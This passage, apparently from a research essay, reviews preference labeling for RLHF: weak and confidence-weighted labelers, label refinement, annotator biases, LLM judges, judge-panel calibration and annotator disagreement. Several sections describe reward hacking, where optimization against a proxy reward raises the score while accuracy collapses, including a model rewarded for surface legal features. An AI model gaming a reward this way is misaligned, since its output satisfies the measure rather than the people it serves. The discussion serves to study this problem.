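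Calling the labeler a substitute for annotators is also somewhat misleading, since it learned from about 50,000 human-labeled pairs. When people labeled only a sixteenth of the data, which saves more human labeling, the weak labels still did about as well as human ones (4.31 against 4.37). The labeler is a small reward model, and it may work well partly because it learned from many annotators. Fitting thousands of people's choices averages out some of their carelessness, whereas each human label in the other half of the data records one person's choice.

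### Weighting the labels by confidence

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* keeps this design but makes two changes. It trains the small model directly as a reward model instead of using DPO, and it weights each pair by the small model's confidence, using the formula given above. The first change raised OPT-125M's agreement with annotators on HH-RLHF from 52.1% to 63.8%. Tao and Li reported 60.6% for the older method, so the 52.1% baseline may be weaker than the original, although the data and training differed.

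Each result is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's response above that of its starting point, a version fine-tuned on preferred responses. The weighted method reached 70.3% with 20% of the human labels, and standard DPO reached 69.7% with all of them. The table compares results using 30% of the labels with results using all of them. The small labeler was OPT-125M for the OPT model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for Qwen 2.5 7B.

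| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted weak labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weighted weak labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, which is stronger evidence than their 0.6-point lead in the main result. That lead is too small to mean much, because each result comes from a single training run and most scores varied by 1 to 5 points across three parts of the test data. The human-label baseline for OPT-1.3B on the combined HH-RLHF data is also inconsistent, at 64.4% in one of the paper's tables and 71.5% in another, for what looks like the same setup.

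The measure could also mislead if the team compared each model with its own starting point, because a worse start would make a model look better. The starting points can differ because the starting models also learned from preferred responses, and the weak and human labels disagree about which responses those are. Comparing the two trained models directly avoids this problem. On all four datasets in the table, the Qwen model trained on weighted weak labels gave responses that the reward model scored higher than those of the one trained on human labels more than half of the time.

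When GPT-4 compared larger models with their starting points, the models trained on weighted weak labels also had higher win rates in most cases than those trained on the original labels. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 83.1% with weighted weak labels and 77.8% with the original labels, while the 13-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 56.3% and 53.1%. One of the three datasets behind these averages is UltraFeedback, whose "human" labels come from GPT-4.

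The weighting itself seems to help. On the combined HH-RLHF data, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 75.2% with labels weighted by $2(q-0.5)$, compared with 71.3% when trained on only the most confident 30% of labels, weighted equally. Using the raw probability $q$ as the weight gave 70.1%. Raw probabilities still give a label with $q=0.5$ half the weight of a certain one, whereas $2(q-0.5)$ gives it zero weight.

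A label model also produces probabilities, so a developer could apply the same weighting formula to a combined ranking. The results are less likely to carry over, because this labeler learned its confidence from thousands of human labels. Weighting by a label model's confidence could give the most influence to pairs on which all the sources make the same mistake.

### When preference training does not help

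Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) reached a much less encouraging result in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. Here, "weak supervision" means one unreliable supervisor, not several combined sources. They wanted to know what happens when a task is too hard for its human supervisors, so they made the supervision unreliable in both stages of training. A small model wrote the example answers that a larger model learned to imitate, and another version of the small model then chose between pairs of the larger model's responses for DPO.

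The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and a mix of ordinary and unsafe instructions (SaferPaca). Supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the models they supervised had 7 or 70 billion. The team checked the mathematics answers against the correct ones, ran the queries on real databases, and had GPT-4o judge the responses to instructions.

The model trained to imitate the flawed examples still outperformed its supervisor. Training it further with DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO did help on GSM8K when the team replaced the small model's choices with perfectly reliable ones, so the unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem.

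The team explains this in terms of $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty. With a small $\beta$, the model learned to fit the supervisor's mistakes, and its accuracy fell. A large $\beta$ prevented this but kept the model too close to the starting model, which had copied many errors from the examples. When the comparisons were unreliable, only a narrow range of settings gave any improvement.

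Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to repair the examples instead. They train two models on different halves of the examples, and each writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen. The supervisor compares each new answer with the old one, and the better-rated answer stays in the dataset. At most 15% of the examples change per round. Each round then trains a fresh model on the repaired set, which allows large changes without building on the previous model's mistakes. This method beat DPO by a few percentage points in all four small-model experiments. Replacing examples without asking the supervisor made the results worse, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

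A test with people gave a similar result. Paid workers had one or two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest" as a natural forest missing from maps, and another replaced that answer with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved more when the comparisons were used to repair the examples than when they were used for DPO. DPO did improve the model here, though, probably because people can compare ordinary answers fairly well even in a hurry.

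### Why the results differ

Tao and Li compared weak labels with human labels, while Ye and colleagues tested whether preference training on weak labels improves a model at all. These questions differ because weak labels can match human ones on a dataset where neither helps much. On the Reddit summaries, unweighted weak labels left four OPT models no better on average than their starting points (50.0%), and human labels reached only 55.2%.

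The labelers also faced different pairs. OPT-125M labeled pairs from the dataset it had trained on, whereas Ye's supervisors had to judge new responses from a larger model in each round. The confidence-weighting team had the same difficulty when it used its small labeler on new responses during training. Performance was substantially worse than with a dedicated reward model, which the team attributes to the new responses being unlike the labeler's training data. This limits how much a small labeler can save when a developer needs fresh comparisons.

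The choice of measure probably also contributes. A reward model and a small labeler can both favor fuller, more confident answers, in which case training on the labeler's preferences raises the reward model's score. Checking mathematics answers for correctness gives no credit for fullness or confidence. Ye's tasks also contain errors that a small supervisor can't detect, while many HH-RLHF pairs differ mainly in helpfulness or tone.

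None of the three experiments combined several sources. Tao and Li also trained two other small models, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, as labelers, but didn't combine the models' votes. Each did about as well as human labels when used alone. If three labelers each matched annotators 60.6% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would match them 66% of the time. But three small models trained on the same human labels would probably share many errors, so voting would help less.

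Ye's findings may be relevant to combined rankings even though they come from a single supervisor, because merging sources removes their independent errors but leaves the shared ones, which DPO can exploit. The repair method would also work with a combined ranking. Several sources could rank the existing example alongside new responses, and the top-ranked response would become the new example, similar to how Hu and colleagues trained models on PGED's top choices.

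## Do the combined rankings follow what annotators value?

Most tests of weak rankings count how often the rankings match annotators' choices. But a choice is only partial evidence of what an annotator values, because it doesn't by itself show why they chose that response or which response they would endorse after checking the facts and thinking it over.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Response A says it's fine and lists doses. Response B says in one sentence that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, so it's best to ask a pharmacist first. An annotator with 30 seconds per pair chooses A because it gives a clear answer. The combined ranking from a set of simple rules also puts A first, because A is longer and contains more numbers.

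The panel chose the same response as the annotator but for different reasons, and on another prompt it would rank a long, muddled response above a short, clear one. Its choice also differs from what the annotator would endorse, since almost anyone who learned that A is wrong would switch to B. Ordinary preference data records only the choice, but a reward model has to infer the reasons behind it to score responses that nobody has compared.

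### What drives annotators' choices

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early study of the reasons behind annotators' ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

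The team then told the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, without telling the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses. By the team's count, unsure responses contained fewer factual errors than normal ones, probably because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

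Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. That could mean that people reward confidence or that better responses sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models also differed in other ways.

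Hosking's team chose in advance which features to test, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned them from the data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes the difference between two responses using a few features from a list of 32. A language model named each feature from examples. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

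| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 |
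| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The sustainability result describes the annotators' choices correctly but can mislead readers about the reasons for them. Three-quarters of the annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, describe themselves as politically center or left, so few of them are likely to object to environmental concern itself. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The annotators rejected those responses for being off-topic, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when someone asks about it.

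On Chatbot Arena, the penalty for refusals came largely from pairs in which one model correctly declined a toxic request and the other complied. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right response on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. After Movva's team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The reversed labels are closer to what a developer wants, but some voters may well still prefer the responses they chose.

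These effects are correlations. They also provide little evidence of how much annotators care about accuracy, because the team removed prompts with objectively correct answers. But the features seem to capture some of the reasons people give for their choices. In a sample of 5,000 choices with written explanations, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that were absent.

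Some features also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Someone writing a rule about tone therefore needs to know whose preferences it should predict.

### How language-model judges differ from people

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges agreed with people on roughly 70% of about 27,700 pairs. But all three judges favored concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and openness to uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. The judges also preferred responses about emotions and empathy to ones about personal growth and resilience more strongly than people did. GPT-5.1 and Claude penalized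 compliance with harmful requests by about six points more than people did.

A label model may mistake a preference that all three judges share for quality, as in the example of judges that follow length.

On questions about law and academic life from Reddit, Wedgwood and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Either GPT-5.1's judgments are nearly the opposite of these users' or there is an error in the data or the scoring, so I wouldn't put much weight on the features found in this dataset.

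In creative writing, people and language-model judges can disagree about which model is better overall. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 20 pairs of stories from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it writes, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. Human readers preferred R1's story 43% of the time on average, while a language-model judge preferred R1's story 75% to 95% of the time on every quality except authenticity.

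*DSArena* (2026) compares people and judges on reports that are harder to evaluate. Its 779 users submitted their own data-analysis tasks, voted between two anonymous reports, and could select reasons for each vote. The most common reasons were that the winning report was more complete (61% of votes with reasons), was more accurate (nearly half), and had better charts (32%). With the models and other measured features held fixed, reports with more charts and tables were more likely to win, but reports with more words were not.

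GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro then judged 500 of the pairs, and each agreed with the users on 66% or 67%. In 37 of these pairs, the judges thought one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report between 68% and 78% of the time, while the users chose it 41% of the time. Users often gave accuracy as a reason for their votes, so some probably wanted the more correct report but couldn't tell which it was.

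However, 37 pairs is a small sample, and the judges themselves decided which reports were more correct. The sampled pairs may also be atypical. Among them, users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time and judges chose it 57% of the time, the study's largest gap for any feature. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more figures only 57% of the time.

Judges can also agree on the qualities of two responses and still choose differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, but they differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. For instance, one version of Google's Gemma gave empathy more weight than correctness.

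Agreement was much lower for some of the attributes that matter most. When judges disagreed overall, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. Seven people also tended to agree on attributes and disagree overall, but they rated just 23 cases, most of them chosen because the models disagreed.

### Agreement before and after training

A ranking source can agree closely with annotators on ordinary responses even if it only tracks a feature that correlates with quality. This becomes a problem when training pushes that feature far beyond its usual range.

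Suppose that a source ranks responses only by how sure they sound, and that annotators always prefer a correct response to a wrong one. In this example, 49% of the starting model's responses are hedged, 50% are confident, and 1% are absolute, meaning that they admit no doubt. Of the hedged responses, 60% are correct, compared with 80% of the confident ones and 30% of the absolute ones. When exactly one response in a pair is correct and the two differ in tone, the source agrees with the annotators 70% of the time, about the same rate as InstructGPT's reward models achieved with new annotators.

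Now suppose RLHF uses this source as its reward $r$, scoring hedged responses 0, confident ones 1 and absolute ones 2. The table applies the formula behind DPO, in which the best possible model's probabilities are proportional to the starting model's probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

| $\beta$ | Average score | Absolute responses | Correct responses |
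|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 1% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 4% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 12% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 52% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | nearly 100% | 30% |

The score keeps rising while accuracy improves a little and then collapses. The original agreement rate does not predict this, because absolute responses appear in only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs. A source that ranked absolute responses last would have agreed with annotators 73% of the time, barely above the original rate, but training on it would have raised accuracy toward 80%.

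*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a more general version of this result. If a reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, RLHF changes the probabilities by an extra factor that depends on how the spurious feature varies among equally acceptable responses.

Experiments have found the same rise and fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually make responses worse, as judged by a stronger one. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of many responses. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less.

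*Better Call Reward* (2026), which is closer to the case of simple rules, rewarded a legal reasoning model for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The two rewards were barely correlated during training, so the experiment shows how easily a model can satisfy surface rules but is less informative about sources that initially agree well with people.

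However, human labels have the same weakness. Crowdworkers reward confident errors, Chatbot Arena's voters reward compliance with toxic requests, and *DSArena*'s users often chose the report that the judges considered less correct. A language model trained hard enough on any of these preferences could also go wrong. In some cases, a panel of good judges might be closer to what people would endorse than quick human votes are.

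I think the reply is right about human labels that a developer collects once and never updates. But annotators who see new responses during training may notice when many of them are wrong answers stated in absolute terms, whereas a rule that rewards confidence will keep rewarding such answers. Still, the crowdworkers' record with assertive errors suggests that people won't always notice, and a panel that includes a capable fact-checking judge might do better.

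One experiment could decide whether combined rankings are worse in this respect:

- Label the same pairs with annotators and with the combined sources, and train a reward model on each set.
- Train language models against both reward models at several values of $\beta$.
- Have people with enough time and tools to check facts compare the results at each value.

If quality peaks sooner or falls further with the combined rankings than with human labels, the combined rankings have a weakness that human labels don't share to the same extent. If the two curves look alike, the argument applies to preference training in general. Ye and colleagues ran a fairly similar test, but they compared one small model with a perfectly reliable supervisor, not combined sources with ordinary annotators.

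A test that needs fewer resources would be to rewrite responses so that only one feature changes, such as length or tone, and see which reward model's score changes more. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model meant to ignore such changes when the feature has no causal effect on the true reward. But deciding which features have no effect requires a value judgment. For example, annotators might, on reflection, endorse a preference for bullet points, because lists can make an answer easier to use.

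### Correcting a panel with human labels

A random sample of 400 human-labeled pairs is enough to measure a combined ranking's agreement with annotators to within about 5 percentage points. Some of those labels should cover responses from the trained language model, since the original responses might contain hardly any examples of behaviors it learned in training. One can also use the labels to correct the ranking by choosing judges, learning their weights, or adjusting the panel's probabilities.

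*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) tests learned weights. Ten judges each scored 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback on a different rubric, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. A small model then learned to predict a preference score from the ten scores. The table shows how much of the variation in preference scores each method explained.

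| Method | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Average of ten judges, rescaled by regression | 0.544 |
| Learned combination (small neural network) | 0.578 |

More than half of the gain over the plain average comes from rescaling that average. Rescaling can make predicted scores more accurate, but it doesn't change the order of the responses, so the benefit for rankings is probably smaller than the headline 15% improvement.

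A language model also simulated the "human" preferences by playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The team picked one persona at random to score each response. Predicting the average of all 14 personas was easier, with an $R^2$ of 0.695 for a similar model. The experiment therefore shows that a learned combination can predict preferences simulated by a language model, but it doesn't establish how well the method predicts the preferences of actual people.

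Cao and colleagues learned weights for attributes rather than for judges, using labels that came partly from people and partly from AI models and benchmarks. They kept each judge's 87 attribute comparisons fixed and changed only how much each comparison counted toward the final choice. Learning the weights from all the training labels raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

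With only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting improved the four judges tested by 1.7 to 4.1 points and beat fine-tuning them on the same labels. Fine-tuning on the full training set did better than reweighting for three of the four. Reweighting can correct a judge's priorities, but it can't supply facts the judge lacks, such as when Nebraska became a state.

With a few hundred labels, a developer could instead pick the most accurate judges, or keep them all and calibrate the panel. Calibration adjusts the panel's probabilities so that, for example, verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping the whole panel. If the judges' reliabilities were known exactly, an extra judge could never make the best possible prediction worse. If the judges' errors are independent, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one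 that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its votes.

Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models on four benchmarks, using half of each benchmark's labels for calibration and the rest for testing. Before calibration, combining only the best judges worked better than combining the whole panel. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the three most accurate judges combined were right on 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for all 38. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.7% and 93.6%.

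After calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss than the best five judges. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct response. The full panel's loss was 0.016 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.019 for the best five, and 0.006 on the harder RewardBench 2, compared with 0.013. The full panel also seemed to need fewer labels, reaching a loss of 0.01 on RewardBench with 75, while the best five needed more than 300.

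These losses look implausibly low. Whenever a prediction favors the wrong response, that pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.016 would require an accuracy of at least 97.7%. The panel was right 74% of the time before calibration, and adjusting the probabilities shouldn't add that much information about which response is better. This could happen if the correct response always had the same label, because the calibration step could then learn to predict that label regardless of the judges' outputs.

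Because these losses are unexplained, the raw accuracies are a safer guide, and they favor picking the best judges. This also suits standard DPO, which uses only which response won each pair. The benchmarks contain mostly reference answers, so the results may not carry over to annotators' preferences. On six preference datasets, Li tried weighting comparisons by outside signs of their reliability, such as the annotator's proficiency in English. The weighting made practically no difference on four datasets and made predictions worse on the other two.

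Human labels can also correct an average without identifying which individual verdicts are wrong. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use this idea to rank models. They combine many comparisons by a language-model judge with a smaller set that both the judge and people have labeled. In its simplest form, the estimate of how often people prefer a model's responses is

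$$\hat\theta = J_{\text{large}} + \left(H_{\text{small}} - J_{\text{small}}\right)$$

where $J$ is the model's win rate according to the judge and $H$ its win rate according to people. Suppose the judge prefers a model's responses 60% of the time in the large set. In the small set, the judge prefers them 61% of the time and people 54%. The judge overrates the model by 7 points there, so the corrected estimate is 53%. The full method can also give the judge's comparisons less weight when they are less useful.

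The method gives each model a range of ranks, such as second to fourth, instead of a single rank. A developer chooses a coverage probability, for example 95%. With enough data, every model's true rank falls within its range with at least that probability, however poor the judge is. A poor judge only makes the ranges wider. The guarantee requires the human-labeled comparisons to come from the same distribution as the other comparisons.

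Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 models with 6,336 comparisons, using human labels for only 990 of them. The baseline rankings used human labels for all 6,336. With GPT-4's comparisons alone, the most likely position differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 models. Adding the 990 human labels reduced this to 3.

The method can't produce useful ranges for the four responses to a single prompt, because it needs many comparisons for each item it ranks. But the same correction works for averages over a preference dataset. It could estimate how often annotators prefer the longer response, or how often they agree with the panel on medical questions. If the panel chose longer responses 10 percentage points more often than annotators did, a developer would know the panel's choices needed correcting, but not which pairs to change.

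All these corrections move a panel toward the labels people supply. If the labels are quick votes, the panel will reward confident errors and whatever else quick voters like. Since a correction may need only a few hundred labels, a developer could afford to pay annotators to take longer over each one. They could look up the facts, read an expert's criticism of each response, and then revise their choice. Careful annotators will still disagree on some pairs, but their choices should be closer than quick votes to what they would endorse.

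Another option is to keep the ordinary labels and model the annotators' limits. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true values. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models built with existing methods. For the question about ibuprofen, such a model could give less weight to a hurried choice by someone who knows little about drug interactions.

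## What happens when annotators disagree with one another?

Label models like Shin's assume that each prompt has one true ranking and that every departure from it is an error. This assumption suits arithmetic but is harder to defend for a question like "What is inflation?", where one person wants two sentences and another wants a worked example.

Suppose ten annotators compare a brief answer with a detailed one on thousands of prompts, and both answers are always accurate. Six annotators always choose the brief answer and four always choose the detailed one. Nobody is careless. Any two annotators with the same taste have an agreement of 1, and any two with opposite tastes have an agreement of −1. For one of the four, grouped with two of the six, the triplet identity gives

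$$c^2 = \frac{(-1)\times(-1)}{1} = 1$$

so this annotator's correlation with the truth is either 1 or −1. The usual assumption, that sources are better than random on average, settles the sign in favor of the larger group. The label model concludes that the six are always right and the four always wrong.

The model may then do worse than ignore the four annotators who prefer detailed answers. If every annotator votes against their own taste on a random 10% of pairs, the model estimates an accuracy of 90% for the six who prefer brief answers and 10% for the four, which gives log-odds weights of 2.20 and −2.20. The negative weight turns a vote for the detailed answer into evidence for the brief one. When all ten vote according to taste, the model's odds in favor of the brief answer are about 3.5 billion to 1 (9¹⁰ to 1), even though four of the ten chose the detailed one.

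Real pairs also differ in ways other than length. Suppose length decides half of the pairs, and in each of the others one answer is more accurate and each annotator chooses it 90% of the time. The four now agree with the six exactly half the time across all pairs, so the model estimates their accuracy at 50% and gives them no weight. It therefore also ignores their choices on the pairs that differ in accuracy, where they are as reliable as the six.

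A majority vote would also choose the brief answer nearly every time, but it would preserve the 6–4 split, which a developer could use as a soft label of 0.6. Even with that label, ordinary training can shut out the minority. A reward model that learns the 60% exactly scores the brief answer 0.41 higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF turns an even mix of brief and detailed answers into one that is 98% brief. Using the label model instead adds false certainty and hides the fact that some annotators preferred the detailed answer.

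Patterns of agreement can distinguish dissent from carelessness. Someone who answers at random agrees with nobody beyond chance, while the four dissenters agree with each other. In the example with mixed pairs, a model that assumes one truth predicts an agreement of 0 between two of the four, but the actual figure is 0.64. *CARE* uses such mismatches to detect a second hidden factor. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a label model that lets subgroups of annotators have different true labels while still filtering out spam.

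### How much disagreement is carelessness?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

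The team then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned causes, sometimes more than one per pair. The table gives the main ones.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

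Sensible people differ on most of these. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other's inferences. If annotators disagree about whether a long response is better than a short one, length is the obvious explanation, even if the actual cause was that one annotator was tired.

Asking the same person twice is a better way to separate stable taste from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They again preferred a response they had first called "much better" 73.9% of the time, and one they had called "slightly better" 58.6% of the time. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, slight preferences look like poor evidence of lasting taste, and the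 best candidates for lasting differences in taste are pairs where annotators strongly prefer opposite responses.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices don't express a preference. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to the lack of any real opinion and 32% to judgments constructed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. These percentages cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how much of the whole dataset is noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that the same person judges differently as the conditions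 of the work change.

However, removing inconsistent annotators also shifts the ratings. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as noise that favors permissive judgments. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who filters for consistency also gets a stricter model.

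A dataset can't show whether annotators' disagreement on a pair is noise or a consistent difference between them unless the same people judged the pair more than once.

### Giving less weight to contested pairs

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to human annotators. Its framework, RGPO (reliability-guided preference optimization), gives each annotator nine probabilities, one for each combination of vote and true preference (A, B or a tie). RGPO uses these probabilities to estimate the true preference for every pair of responses, updates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the values converge. An annotator's reliability is the probability of a correct vote, averaged over the three possible true preferences.

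RGPO drops every pair for which a tie is the most probable answer. For the rest, it multiplies the DPO loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the vote, with each person's vote counted in proportion to their reliability. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the weighted vote is evenly split. The setting $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight responds to disagreement. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight runs from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so a contested pair still counts for more than half as much as an uncontested one.

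This weight doesn't protect the four annotators who like detail. If RGPO treated all ten annotators as equally reliable, a 6–4 vote would get a weight of 0.51. But leaving ties aside, the six have a reliability of 0.9 and the four have 0.1, which turns the 6–4 vote into roughly 93 to 7 and raises the weight to 0.78. RGPO lowers the weight when annotators it rates as reliable disagree, but here it rates only the six as reliable.

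The team tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models, with the AlpacaEval rates corrected for length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with its starting point.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
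| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 | 50.8 | 78.2 |
| MultiPref, DPO with RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 77.1 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 74.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO with RGPO | 31.8 | 36.7 | 46.4 | 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 | 6.1 | 31.0 | 56.7 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO with RGPO | 40.3 | 26.1 | 38.5 | 64.9 |

RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores in the full comparison, and the other four fell by about a point or less. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly wrong, but some of those models still ended up worse than before training.

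For Llama on MultiPref, most of the gain came from the inferred labels rather than the weights. Using the labels alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.6 to 37.5. Part of that gain may come from discarding close calls, because the share of ties rose from 12% under a plain vote to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Discarding a contested pair is also gentler on the minority of annotators than training the model to treat their preference as wrong.

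HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the team treated everyone who gave the first judgment on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The six resulting "annotators" differed in their scoring habits, but the gains on this dataset are weak evidence that RGPO works by learning which people are reliable.

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection about taste. They write that the latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and call it a statistical estimator that turns conflicting annotations into a coherent signal. That is a reasonable description of the output, but the calculation still lowers a person's estimated reliability for departing from the inferred answer, however consistently they do so.

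There is a good case for the method when disagreement is mostly noise. Some annotators click at random, and giving their votes the same weight as others' makes everyone's preferences harder to learn. A developer who needs a single default style may also be content to follow the majority, since a user who wants more detail can ask for it.

The harm is greater when a minority needs something that the majority merely finds tiresome. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, including it raises average welfare by 1.2 points but loses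 the vote by 80% to 20%. A reliability model would then rate the low-income students as unreliable annotators.

RGPO's benchmarks couldn't reveal such a drawback, because a language model picks the winner in both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that Arena-Hard's judge picked a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, almost the same rate as for pairs on which they agreed.

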